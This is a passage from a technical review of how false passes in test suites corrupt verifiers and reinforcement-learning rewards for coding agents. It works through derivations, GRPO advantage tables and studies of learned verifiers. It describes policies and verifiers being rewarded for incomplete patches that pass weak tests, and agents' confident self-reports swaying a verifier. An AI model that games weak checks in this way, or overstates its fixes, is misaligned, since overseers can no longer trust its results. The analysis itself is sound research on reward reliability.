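When r = 0, the score can also be written as 1 − P(wrong)(1 − f), which is one minus the probability that the patch is wrong and the tests catch it. That probability is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. In effect, the verifier ranks patches by how rarely the tests catch an error in them. B scores higher than A whenever f for patches like B is above 0.55.

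The audits described above don't give f for separate kinds of patch, so it is hard to say how often real patches reach such a rate. Weak tests can reverse the ranking of attempts at a task only if they pass some wrong attempts more often than others. The logic errors and incomplete fixes that dominate Yu and colleagues' sample suggest that such differences are common.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) asked programmers to review model-written tests for 300 short Python solutions. The reviewers called 53.6% of the tests correct but incomplete, and only 21% both correct and complete. Gureja and colleagues conclude that false passes come mostly from gaps in coverage, and less from faulty test logic.

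In the same study, 49% of the solutions that failed the model's tests passed tests written by the junior programmers, which suggests that the model's tests may have rejected many correct solutions. Agreement between the model's tests and the expert-reviewed ones was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the expert-reviewed tests are right, correct and wrong solutions passed the model's tests almost equally often, so f and r summed to nearly 1. A verifier can learn little from such test results, even if f and r are constant. The model wrote its tests from a problem description alone, so these figures may not apply to developers' tests for a repository.

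Menon and colleagues show that uneven errors leave the ranking unchanged if they are most common in borderline cases and rarer in clear ones, provided that the two error rates also satisfy a condition on their difference. Human annotators might err this way. Patch B doesn't fit the pattern, because patches like it are more clearly wrong than patch A is, yet their labels are far less reliable. Menon and colleagues also prove that a yes-or-no decision at 0.5 stays the same if, for each input, correct and wrong examples are mislabeled at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Tests break this condition too. In the example, they mislabel 80% of the wrong patches like B and none of the correct ones.

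### Why more data with the same flaw does not help

Shum and colleagues acknowledge that tests mislabel some trajectories, but they believe a verifier can still learn a "denoised" signal from a large and diverse enough dataset. The derivation implies that size alone isn't enough when the errors are systematic.

With 100 examples like patch B, about 84 have the label YES, and the estimate has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is below half a point. More data therefore brings the verifier's score closer to 0.84, while the true chance that such a patch is correct is 0.2. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks does not correct this, because the same tests label them. Shum and colleagues found that calibration improved with more data, but this is not evidence against the problem, since they measured calibration by how well the scores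 match the test results.

Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples doesn't restore the order either. Doubling the weight of passing examples doubles the odds of YES for every patch. A's score rises from 0.64 to 0.78 and B's from 0.84 to 0.91, so B still scores higher.

Adding more diverse collections of tasks is more promising, but only if their tests catch the wrong patches that the existing tests miss. Suppose that half of the examples like B come from tasks where the tests pass only 20% of the wrong patches. The average f for these patches then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and B's score drops to 0.60, below A's. Adding another collection with the same gaps would not lower B's score. If the verifier can recognise the weakly tested repositories, it may still give incomplete patches high scores there.

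### When a verifier can be better than its labels

The same averaging can help the verifier reject incomplete patches. The hidden tests are not part of its input, so it often cannot distinguish tasks with weak tests from the others. Suppose agents often drop an optional argument and the tests on most tasks catch the mistake. The verifier then learns to associate a dropped argument with NO. It may give a low score to the pandas patch that ignores `into=`, even though that patch is labelled YES. This can happen only if most of the relevant tests catch the mistake and the verifier can detect it from the patch.

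A verifier also starts out as a language model that already knows a great deal about code. The derivation describes a verifier that fits its labels perfectly, but a short or restricted training run might preserve some of that earlier knowledge. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* offers a possible hint of this. With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, selected a passing patch 29.8% of the time, compared with 27.2% when all the weights were trained. The paper suggests that the restriction acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. However, both figures count patches that pass, so they don't measure whether the restricted verifier was any better at rejecting false passes.

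A model's earlier knowledge does not always help it verify code. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general reasoning model not yet trained as a verifier, judge 43,445 trajectories. It recognised only 51 of the 14,704 that had failed their tests, and for nearly all the other failed ones it either judged them correct or answered in the wrong format.

Comparing several patches makes errors easier to find. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan et al., 2025) presents R4P, a verifier that reads four patches for the same issue and lists the correct ones. If one patch handles a case that the others ignore, the comparison reveals the omission. Comparison helped even before verifier training, when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 79% of failing patches if it judged them singly and 31% if it judged them in groups.

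### Verifiers that reason still train on test results

R4P and the SWE-Critix verifier write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and both are trained by reinforcement learning, but the target is still the test result. R4P's reward is the share of its four verdicts that match the labels. Suppose R4P detects that the pandas patch ignores `into=` and leaves the patch off its list of correct ones. The patch is labelled correct because it passed the tests, so R4P loses a quarter of the maximum reward even though its verdict was right.

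Xu and colleagues want to replace tests with a verifier partly because tests miss edge cases. Yet they used test results to label the training data for their verifier, R4P. The data consists of 14,628 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for SWE-Gym tasks, about 30% of them labelled correct. The team discarded some of the failing patches to balance the classes, but describes no check of the passing ones. R4P's 72.2% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified also measures agreement with test results.

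SWE-Critix rewards a verdict with +1 if it agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. Patches like B pass the tests 84% of the time, so answering YES earns an average of 0.84 − 0.16 = +0.68, and answering NO earns −0.68. The verifier therefore maximizes its reward by accepting all of them, although 80% are wrong. Reasoning can help the verifier predict the test result, but the reward gives it no incentive to disagree with a result it can predict.

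An earlier stage of SWE-Critix may add to the problem. GPT-5.5 compares a passing and a failing trajectory for the same issue and writes an account of why one succeeded and the other failed. The new verifier learns from these accounts. If the passing patch is a false pass, GPT-5.5 has to explain an incomplete fix as if it were correct, and the verifier may learn to defend such fixes with plausible reasons.

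After both stages, the verifier agreed with the tests on 78% of the held-out trajectories. Always answering YES would have scored about 66%, the share of those trajectories that pass. On the R2E-Gym part, the verifier scored only 62%, below the 68% that always answering YES would have scored. Hu and Chong suggest that the smaller amount of R2E-Gym data may explain the weak result. The verifier also judged 36% of all failing trajectories successful. Since these trajectories failed the tests, false passes in the training data need not be the cause of these errors.

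### Confident language as a cue

A verifier that reads whole trajectories can pick up signs of success that have little to do with the patch. *R2E-Gym* examined where its verifier's attention fell when it scored an incorrect SymPy trajectory as correct. In one of the two passages with the most attention, the agent says it has handled edge cases and kept backward compatibility, and in the other it says the fix works. An agent that has overlooked an edge case can make the same claims, so they are a poor guide to whether a patch is complete.

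High attention to a passage doesn't prove that it decided the score. A better test is to train verifiers without parts of the trajectory, as R2E-Gym also did:

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy | Pass rate of the best-scoring of 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

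The paper concludes that agents' thoughts play a considerable role. This is true for accuracy, since removing the thoughts causes most of the loss. The rest of the trajectory, which includes useful evidence such as the output of commands the agent ran, matters more for selecting the best attempt. These results also don't link the verifier's reliance on an agent's confident tone to false passes. Agents probably sound confident more often when they have succeeded, so a verifier trained on perfect labels could also learn to rely on it.

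### The missing experiment

A direct test of the derivation would be to train the same verifier twice on the same trajectories, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones, and compare the scores the two versions give to incomplete patches. A literature search found no such experiment. The claim that false passes lead a verifier to favour incomplete patches therefore rests on the derivation and on indirect evidence that test errors are systematic.

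The closest result comes from a study that changed the source of the labels. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained some verifiers only on SWE-Gym trajectories and others partly on real users' sessions with a coding agent. The label for each real session was either whether developers merged the pull request or how much of the agent's code survived in it. On held-out sessions, the verifiers trained only on SWE-Gym had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting merging and 0.45 for predicting code survival, no better than guessing. The best verifiers trained partly on real sessions reached 0.64 and 0.69.

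This result doesn't establish that test-based labels are at fault, because the SWE-Gym verifier also did badly at predicting test results. On SWE-bench tasks where some attempts pass and others fail, its choice among eight attempts passed 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. False passes in the labels can't easily explain such a poor result on tests. The two kinds of training data also differed in size and in the work users requested, and developers merge or reject code for many reasons besides correctness.

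A proper comparison would not need much computing by current standards. Shum and colleagues trained on 100,000 trajectories in about 20 hours on four machines. Correcting the labels would take the most work, particularly for incomplete fixes, which the SWE-Gym audit's method misses.

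## Checking a verifier before using it to select or reward patches

Developers usually check a trained verifier on attempts at tasks it has not seen, again using hidden tests to label which attempts are correct. This measures how well the verifier predicts test results. It can't detect whether the verifier has learned to accept the same wrong patches as the tests, because the evaluation also labels those patches correct.

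### Best-of-k, AUC and calibration error

The most direct measure of a verifier is the *best-of-k resolve rate*. An agent makes k attempts at each task, the verifier scores them, and the rate is the share of tasks on which the highest-scoring attempt passes. Choosing at random gives the same rate as a single attempt, and a perfect verifier succeeds on every task where any attempt passes. Shum and colleagues tested their finished verifier, SWE-RM, with k = 32 on SWE-bench Verified. It raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

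*AUC* is the chance that a verifier scores a random passing attempt above a random failing one, and it takes every attempt into account. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts a tie as half. Most pairs of attempts come from two different tasks, so a verifier can raise its AUC by giving higher scores on easy tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined an R2E-Gym verifier's scores for 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. The verifier's AUC was 0.79 over all pairs but 0.75 over pairs from the same task. The lower figure is the relevant one for selection and GRPO because both compare attempts at the same task.

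*Calibration error* measures whether a score can serve as a probability. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score, compare each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that pass, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{pass rate}(B_m) - \text{mean score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is a bin and n is the number of attempts. A verifier that scores every attempt at the overall pass rate has a calibration error of zero, but its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for selection. Averaging over all attempts can also hide overconfidence in the few that are selected, so *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* also computes the error on the selected answers alone.

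### When the evaluation labels have the same gaps

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with the rough proportions found in SWE-Gym. Half pass the tests, 26% of those are wrong, and all the failures are wrong. Two verifiers each accept 90% of the correct patches and 10% of the failing ones. The lenient verifier also accepts 90% of the wrong patches that pass, while the strict one accepts 20%.

| Attempts | Number | Lenient verifier accepts | Strict verifier accepts |
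|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, pass the tests | 370 | 333 | 333 |
| Wrong, pass the tests | 130 | 117 | 26 |
| Wrong, fail the tests | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 500 | 409 |
| Apparent precision | | 90% | 88% |
| True precision | | 67% | 81% |
| Apparent AUC | | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| True AUC | | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. Someone choosing by the apparent figures would pick the worse verifier, because those figures are calculated as if every patch that passes the tests were correct. The lenient verifier's 117 false passes therefore count as successes, and the strict verifier's rejections of 104 of them count as errors.

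The table also shows that label errors can make a verifier look worse than it is, since the strict verifier's measured AUC is lower than its true AUC. Random errors in the evaluation labels would have a similar effect. Test-based labels make a verifier look better than it is to the extent that it makes the same mistakes as the tests, and training on test results encourages those mistakes. This can happen even when the evaluation tasks come from new repositories, because developers wrote those tests for the same purpose and probably left similar gaps.

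Calibration has the same problem. If a verifier's scores match the pass rates exactly, its measured calibration error is zero. In this example, its average score would be 0.50, but only 37% of the attempts are correct. Its calibration error against actual correctness would be 0.13, the share of all attempts that are false passes.

Wrong patches that pass the tests could account for the whole gain that SWE-RM reports from best-of-k selection. Yu and colleagues' lower estimate was that 15.2% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. If that share held for single attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, 56.8% of the attempts would be truly correct. Selection raised the pass rate to 74.6%, but if about 24% of the selected passing patches were wrong, the true rate would still be 56.8%. Nobody has reported the share of wrong patches among SWE-RM's passing selections, so this calculation doesn't show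 that the gain is illusory.

Selecting solutions with one set of tests and grading them with another makes the errors visible. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected solutions to short Python problems with the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then graded those solutions with much larger test suites for the same problems. They point out that using the original tests for both steps would have hidden the gaps they found.

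### More attempts, more convincing mistakes

Suppose 3% of an agent's attempts at a task are wrong patches that the verifier gives a top score. The chance of getting at least one such patch is 22% in eight attempts and 62% in 32. More attempts also produce more correct patches, so the result depends on whether correct or wrong patches are more common among those with the highest scores.

The simplest case is a checker that only accepts or rejects, with an agent that keeps trying until a patch is accepted. If c is again the share of correct attempts, f the false-pass rate and r the false-rejection rate, all for this one task, the accepted patch is correct with probability

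$$\frac{(1-r)c}{(1-r)c + f(1-c)}$$

The upper limit on the success rate is one minus the false-pass share, the fraction of accepted patches that are wrong. More attempts don't change that share, so they can't raise the success rate above the limit. Iyengar gives the exact success rate after k attempts as the limit multiplied by the probability that the checker has accepted a patch by then.

On a hard task with c = 5%, f = 20% and r = 0, the limit is 21%. After eight attempts, there is a 19% chance that the agent has submitted a correct patch, a 70% chance that it has submitted a wrong one, and an 11% chance that no patch has passed.

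Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 solutions per HumanEval problem and applied a penalty for each false pass. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a larger share of the passing solutions to them are wrong. When the penalty for a wrong solution is larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number can be zero.

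Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models have a higher false-pass share, the share of passing solutions that are wrong. It was so high for some models that they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries. Iyengar used the same HumanEval data to measure the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that the original tests accept 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Both results hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of its passing programs is wrong even though its wrong programs pass more often. A false-pass rate measured on one model can therefore be much too low for a stronger one.

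Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, extend the analysis to verifiers that give scores. They use the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls. AUC is the area under this curve. With two attempts, choosing the higher score raises accuracy by

$$c(1-c)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

so AUC and c settle the matter. With very many attempts, accuracy instead approaches

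$$\frac{mc}{mc + 1 - c}$$

where m is the slope of the curve at its starting point. The slope is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive a score at the very top. At c = 0.5, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 90%, and a slope of 1 gives 50%, no better than choosing at random. If correct answers alone reach the top score, the limit is 100%.

Two verifiers can therefore perform alike with a few attempts and very differently with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that results for up to any fixed number of attempts are compatible, to any precision, with accuracy approaching either 0 or 1 as attempts increase. In their experiments on school mathematics, several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy on one question for up to three attempts and then diverged. The theory assumes a single question, independent attempts, a fixed verifier, and true labels for drawing the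 curve. It does not cover an agent that revises its patch in response to the verifier.

More attempts cannot lower accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, which roughly means that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being correct. The patches A and B of the earlier derivation break this condition. A is correct 60% of the time and scores 0.64, while B is correct 20% of the time and scores 0.84. If the agent writes the two kinds equally often, the verifier chooses a B whenever there is one:

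| Attempts | Selected patch passes the tests | Selected patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 20.2% |

A developer who sees only test results would conclude that selection works and that a larger k is better.

### Equal at selection, different as a reward

A verifier used as a reward faces a similar limit. Dorner and colleagues consider training that gives a reward of 1 to every answer scoring above a threshold and penalizes moving away from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to accepted answers, so it is exactly as accurate as resampling. This is the ideal end point of training with a fixed verifier. A real run may stop well short of it or become unstable on the way.

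Shum and colleagues compared two of their early verifiers that were almost equally good at selecting patches, improving the resolve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. However, their AUCs differed by 0.095, and verifier A's calibration error was about a third of verifier B's. When each verifier provided the reward in reinforcement learning, training improved steadily with A but became unstable and collapsed with B.

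Their explanation is that selection uses only the top score, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. Ranking a wrong attempt above a correct one pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and AUC measures how often the verifier does this.

Their argument for calibration is weaker. They treat the raw score as the reward, but their training method uses group-relative advantages, as GRPO does. If a verifier adds 0.2 to every score, its calibration error is 0.2, but the advantages don't change. Only errors that change the relative scores within a task affect the advantages.

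The comparison also can't show which property of the training data caused the collapse. Both verifiers trained on 20,000 examples, but A's came from several collections and models, with two passing examples for every failing one. B's came from a single collection and a different model, with four failing examples for every passing one.

Verifiers with nearly the same AUC can also differ widely in how well they select patches. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.783 and the older SWE-Gym verifier 0.776. Yet when each verifier selects one of 32 attempts, SWE-RM's selection passes 62.0% of the time and the older verifier's 51.2%, which is slightly below the pass rate of a single attempt. The older verifier reads far fewer tokens, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also fits Dorner and colleagues' result that selection among many attempts depends on the very highest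 scores.

In their main reinforcement learning experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM with tests. A patch that passes receives a reward of 1 plus its SWE-RM score, a patch that fails receives only the score, and an unfinished attempt receives the score minus 0.5. The policy trained on this reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone, and led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. Training with SWE-RM alone gave faster early progress but weaker results later, and on the other four benchmarks it roughly matched training on tests alone. Training with a deliberately poor verifier did much worse, reaching 12.0% on SWE-bench Live compared with 20.0% for tests alone.

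The combined reward limits what the verifier can correct. A false pass gets at least 1 and a failing patch at most 1, so even a perfect verifier could not rank a wrongly rejected patch above a false pass. It could still rank correct passing patches above false passes. If the `into=` patch scored 0.2 and a correct one 0.9, their rewards would be 1.2 and 1.9. But SWE-RM learned from test results, by which both patches count as correct. Shum and colleagues did not check the passing patches for errors in training or evaluation, and the 3-point gain is in patches that pass tests.

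### One verifier for filtering and reward

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one verifier at two stages of training, first to filter trajectories for fine-tuning and then to provide the reward. The aim is to avoid building a separate software environment for each repository, which running tests requires. The verifier, also called Dockerless, reads the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. A sub-agent searches the repository for the answer to each question, and the verifier then scores the agent's patch.

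These steps could well reveal that a patch ignores `into=`, since the reference patch respects it, but the training method makes this less likely. Another model, GLM-5, produced example investigations of patches for 3,700 issues, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those whose verdict matched the test result. Because the patch passes the tests, they would have kept an investigation that missed the broken `into=` and discarded one that found it and rejected the patch. The filter was meant to remove bad reasoning, but it also removes the best examples of how to catch a false pass.

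Tests also label the 776 evaluation attempts, and Zeng and colleagues report no check for false passes among them. Dockerless has an AUC of 0.810 on the SWE-bench Verified part, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier open verifier and 0.759 for GPT-5.4 without special training. It still reaches 0.783 without any questions, so most of its lead over the earlier verifiers must come from something else, perhaps the reference patch. Because it needs a reference patch, it can't be used to choose among attempts at a new issue.

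For fine-tuning, Zeng and colleagues kept the 4,000 highest-scoring of 16,000 trajectories. They then ran reinforcement learning from the resulting model with different rewards:

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning, all 16,000 trajectories | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 4,000 random trajectories | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
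| Fine-tuning, 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, Dockerless reward | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning, test reward | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The results suggest that Dockerless can largely replace tests as a source of reward, at least over 50 training steps. They don't show whether it rewards fewer wrong patches than tests do, because tests grade all the final models. Using the same verifier for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also compound its errors. If it misses dropped arguments, fine-tuning teaches the agent to drop them, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing so.

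### Rubrics written by an agent

A verifier need not learn from test results at all. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue without seeing the hidden tests or the reference patch. The items cover the size of the edit, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the code and tests, and behaviour at run time. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each item as met (1) or not met (0), and the patch's score is the weighted average:

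$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, choosing a patch by rubric score from 16 attempts per task gave a passing one for 40.6% of tasks with Qwen3-32B and 54.2% with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Choosing at random gave 22.6% and 39.6%, and perfect choice would have given 51.4% and 65.6%. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each patch was correct gave 37.1% and 50.2%, and running tests written by Claude gave 33.6% and 49.0%.

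The rubric scores have an AUC of 0.886 against the hidden tests. The figures for SWE-RM and Dockerless are lower, but they aren't comparable because the attempts come from a different model. A high AUC against the tests also can't show that rubrics detect what the tests miss, because correctly rejecting a wrong patch that passes the tests lowers the AUC.

Patches that pass the tests but score below 0.7 on the rubric are the more informative cases. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric items these patches failed as useful objections and the other 46% as overly specific, redundant or otherwise mistaken. The useful objections were most often that the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. Nobody ran the patches to confirm the objections, and GPT-5 had also graded the rubrics, so its classifications are not independent.

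A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a patch is wrong. Some rubric items penalise edits that are larger than necessary, and the developers' own fixes lost points on those items too. Rubrics remove the incentive to copy the tests' errors, but the model that writes a rubric can miss `into=` as the test writer did. Adding more models may not help much if they miss the same things. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems.

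### Scoring false passes separately

A better check needs wrong patches that pass the tests and whose errors someone has confirmed by other means. Zhang and colleagues released 484 such patches with SWE-Gym-Verified, their audited version of SWE-Gym, and propose them as a benchmark for verifiers. Each comes with a script that exposes the error. The audit also has about 680 passing patches that both of its models called correct. A developer can score these two groups and a sample of failing patches, leave out patches the audit marked undetermined, and compute two AUCs.

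The first AUC compares correct patches with failing ones. In the table of 1,000 attempts, the lenient and strict verifiers would both get 0.90. The second compares correct patches with false passes, and here the lenient verifier would get 0.50 and the strict one 0.85. A result below 0.5 would mean that the verifier tends to score false passes higher than correct patches, as the derivation predicts for some kinds of patch. Neither Shum and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report such a comparison.

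Both AUCs should compare patches for the same task, or differences in task difficulty will affect the scores. On some tasks, every passing patch except the gold patch is a false pass, so the gold patch has to be the correct example. Label errors also limit the best possible score. If only 10 to 12 of every 15 patches labeled as false passes are really wrong, as the audit's small human check suggests, even a perfect verifier would score about 0.83 to 0.90 on the second AUC.

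Many verifiers, including SWE-RM and Dockerless, were trained on SWE-Gym tasks, so their training data may have included these issues with the faulty labels. A fair check requires first removing the tasks, and preferably every task from the same repositories, from the training data.

The 484 patches all break existing features, so the developer needs another source of incomplete fixes. One source is the set of SWE-bench Verified patches that fail Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests, once the developer has checked that those tests are fair. The strengthened tests can also grade best-of-k selection. The developer has the verifier choose among k patches, for several values of k, and grades each choice with both the original and the strengthened tests. If the gap between the two resolve rates widens as k grows, the verifier is selecting more false passes.

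All 484 patches also come from one nine-billion-parameter model, and a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to recognise. During reinforcement learning the agent changes, and its later patches may contain errors that the early ones didn't. A developer who uses a verifier as the reward should therefore collect passing patches from later checkpoints, confirm which are wrong, and measure the second AUC again.

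## What reinforcement learning does with a false pass

When tests or a verifier provide the reward in reinforcement learning, a false pass gives a wrong patch the reward meant for a correct one. In GRPO, it also changes the advantages of the correct and failing patches in its group.

### Three groups of eight attempts

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many attempts pass. If k of G attempts pass, the GRPO formula becomes

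$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The table applies this to three possible groups. In each one, all the failing patches are really wrong.

| Group | Patches | Advantage from the tests | Advantage from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 3 correct, pass | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| | 1 wrong, passes | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| | 4 wrong, fail | −1.00 | −0.77 |
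| Only false passes | 2 wrong, pass | +1.73 | 0 |
| | 6 wrong, fail | −0.58 | 0 |
| Everything passes | 6 correct, pass | 0 | +0.58 |
| | 2 wrong, pass | 0 | −1.73 |

Suppose the false pass in the mixed group is the patch that ignores `into=`. Training on correct labels would discourage this patch, but training on the test results reinforces it as strongly as each of the three correct patches. It also reinforces the correct patches less than correct labels would, because the fourth pass raises the group's average reward.

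The group whose only passes are false could come from a task that is too hard for the policy. With correct labels, the policy would learn nothing from this group. With the test labels, each false pass gets +1.73, which is more than a correct patch gets in the mixed group under either set of labels. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that updates are noisy when successes are this rare, because the update towards success depends on very few attempts, often only one. On a task the policy can't solve, all of those attempts are false passes.

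When every patch in a group passes, the policy learns nothing from that group. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves this for any group with equal rewards. Correct labels would have strongly discouraged the two wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the GRPO variant DAPO filters out groups with equal rewards.

GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone, so a false pass always has the same advantage as a correct patch in the same group, whatever the group size or normalisation. If one kind of patch becomes common faster than the other, the cause must be something else, such as how often the policy already writes each kind or whether the tests for other tasks catch the same mistake.

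### Random errors and the speed of learning

Most theory about imperfect rewards assumes random errors, which depend only on whether an attempt is correct and are independent from one attempt to the next. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that learning then depends on a single number:

$$J = (1-r) - f$$

J is the share of correct attempts that pass minus the share of wrong attempts that pass. It is also the slope of the line in the verifier derivation above. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a checker that passes correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for a checker that passes wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

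The argument is short. A correct attempt earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, which leaves correct attempts with an expected advantage that is J/σ higher. If p is the policy's share of wrong attempts at a task and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one kind of correct attempt and one kind of wrong attempt,

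$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of change. When J is positive, wrong attempts die out, and the checker's errors affect only how long this takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. The rough figures for SWE-Gym, f = 0.21 and r = 0, would give J = 0.79 and lengthen training by only about a quarter.

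This holds only if nothing else restrains the policy. Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and the smaller J is, the more wrong attempts remain.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no such penalty. They ran each program's tests and then randomly flipped some of the verdicts, at different rates for correct and wrong programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

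| J | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The runs ended after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

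At J = 0.3, false passes harm training more than false rejections do. The cause is more likely in the early stage of learning than in the last. A checker that passes most wrong programs produces rewards with a larger σ, which shrinks the advantages. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 0.7 with false passes alone and 1.6 with false rejections alone. The difference is smaller with groups of only eight, but in the same direction. Rad and colleagues connect the result with their formulas for the last stage, but those formulas predict faster convergence when there are no false rejections, and the run without false rejections did worse.

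### How much random error training tolerates

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) is the usual source for the claim that training tolerates error rates of up to about 15%. Plesner et al. trained models of four to nine billion parameters on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. With error rates up to 15%, the best validation score stayed within two points of the score without errors. The current version of the paper no longer claims a general threshold. It reports a larger set of runs with Qwen3-8B, in which the average score late in training fell by less than one point at error rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%, but the confidence intervals include larger losses.

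The result also depends on how the errors arise. In the main experiments, the researchers invert every test result for all the attempts in a group with probability p, independently for each group. Inverting the results turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, or 0.7A at p = 15%. Each group's advantages still separate correct attempts from wrong ones. They occasionally have the wrong sign, but their average over many groups has the right one.

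Flipping individual attempts does more damage than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, flipping individual attempts lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.901 to 0.864, while flipping whole groups lowered it to 0.886. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% after the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

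None of this is direct evidence about gaps in tests. Plesner and colleagues used MBPP's own tests as their error-free reference, so any gap in those tests affected every run and evaluation. They also say they did not establish robustness to persistent errors.

### Why weak tests break the assumption

If errors were random with f = 0.21, the patch that ignores `into=` would pass about 21 times in 100 and a correct patch would pass every time, so the policy would gradually move away from the wrong patch. But the actual tests accept the wrong patch every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) makes this objection to studies of random errors, noting that checkers in practice usually follow fixed rules.

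With fixed errors, J changes as the policy does. At the rough SWE-Gym proportions of 37 correct patches, 13 false passes and 50 failures per 100 attempts, J starts at 0.79. Training first removes the failures, which never earn a reward. Every remaining wrong patch is then a false pass, so f = 1 and J = 0. All attempts now pass, so the policy stops learning, as in the group where everything passes. If correct patches and false passes have grown in proportion, only 74% of the attempts are correct.

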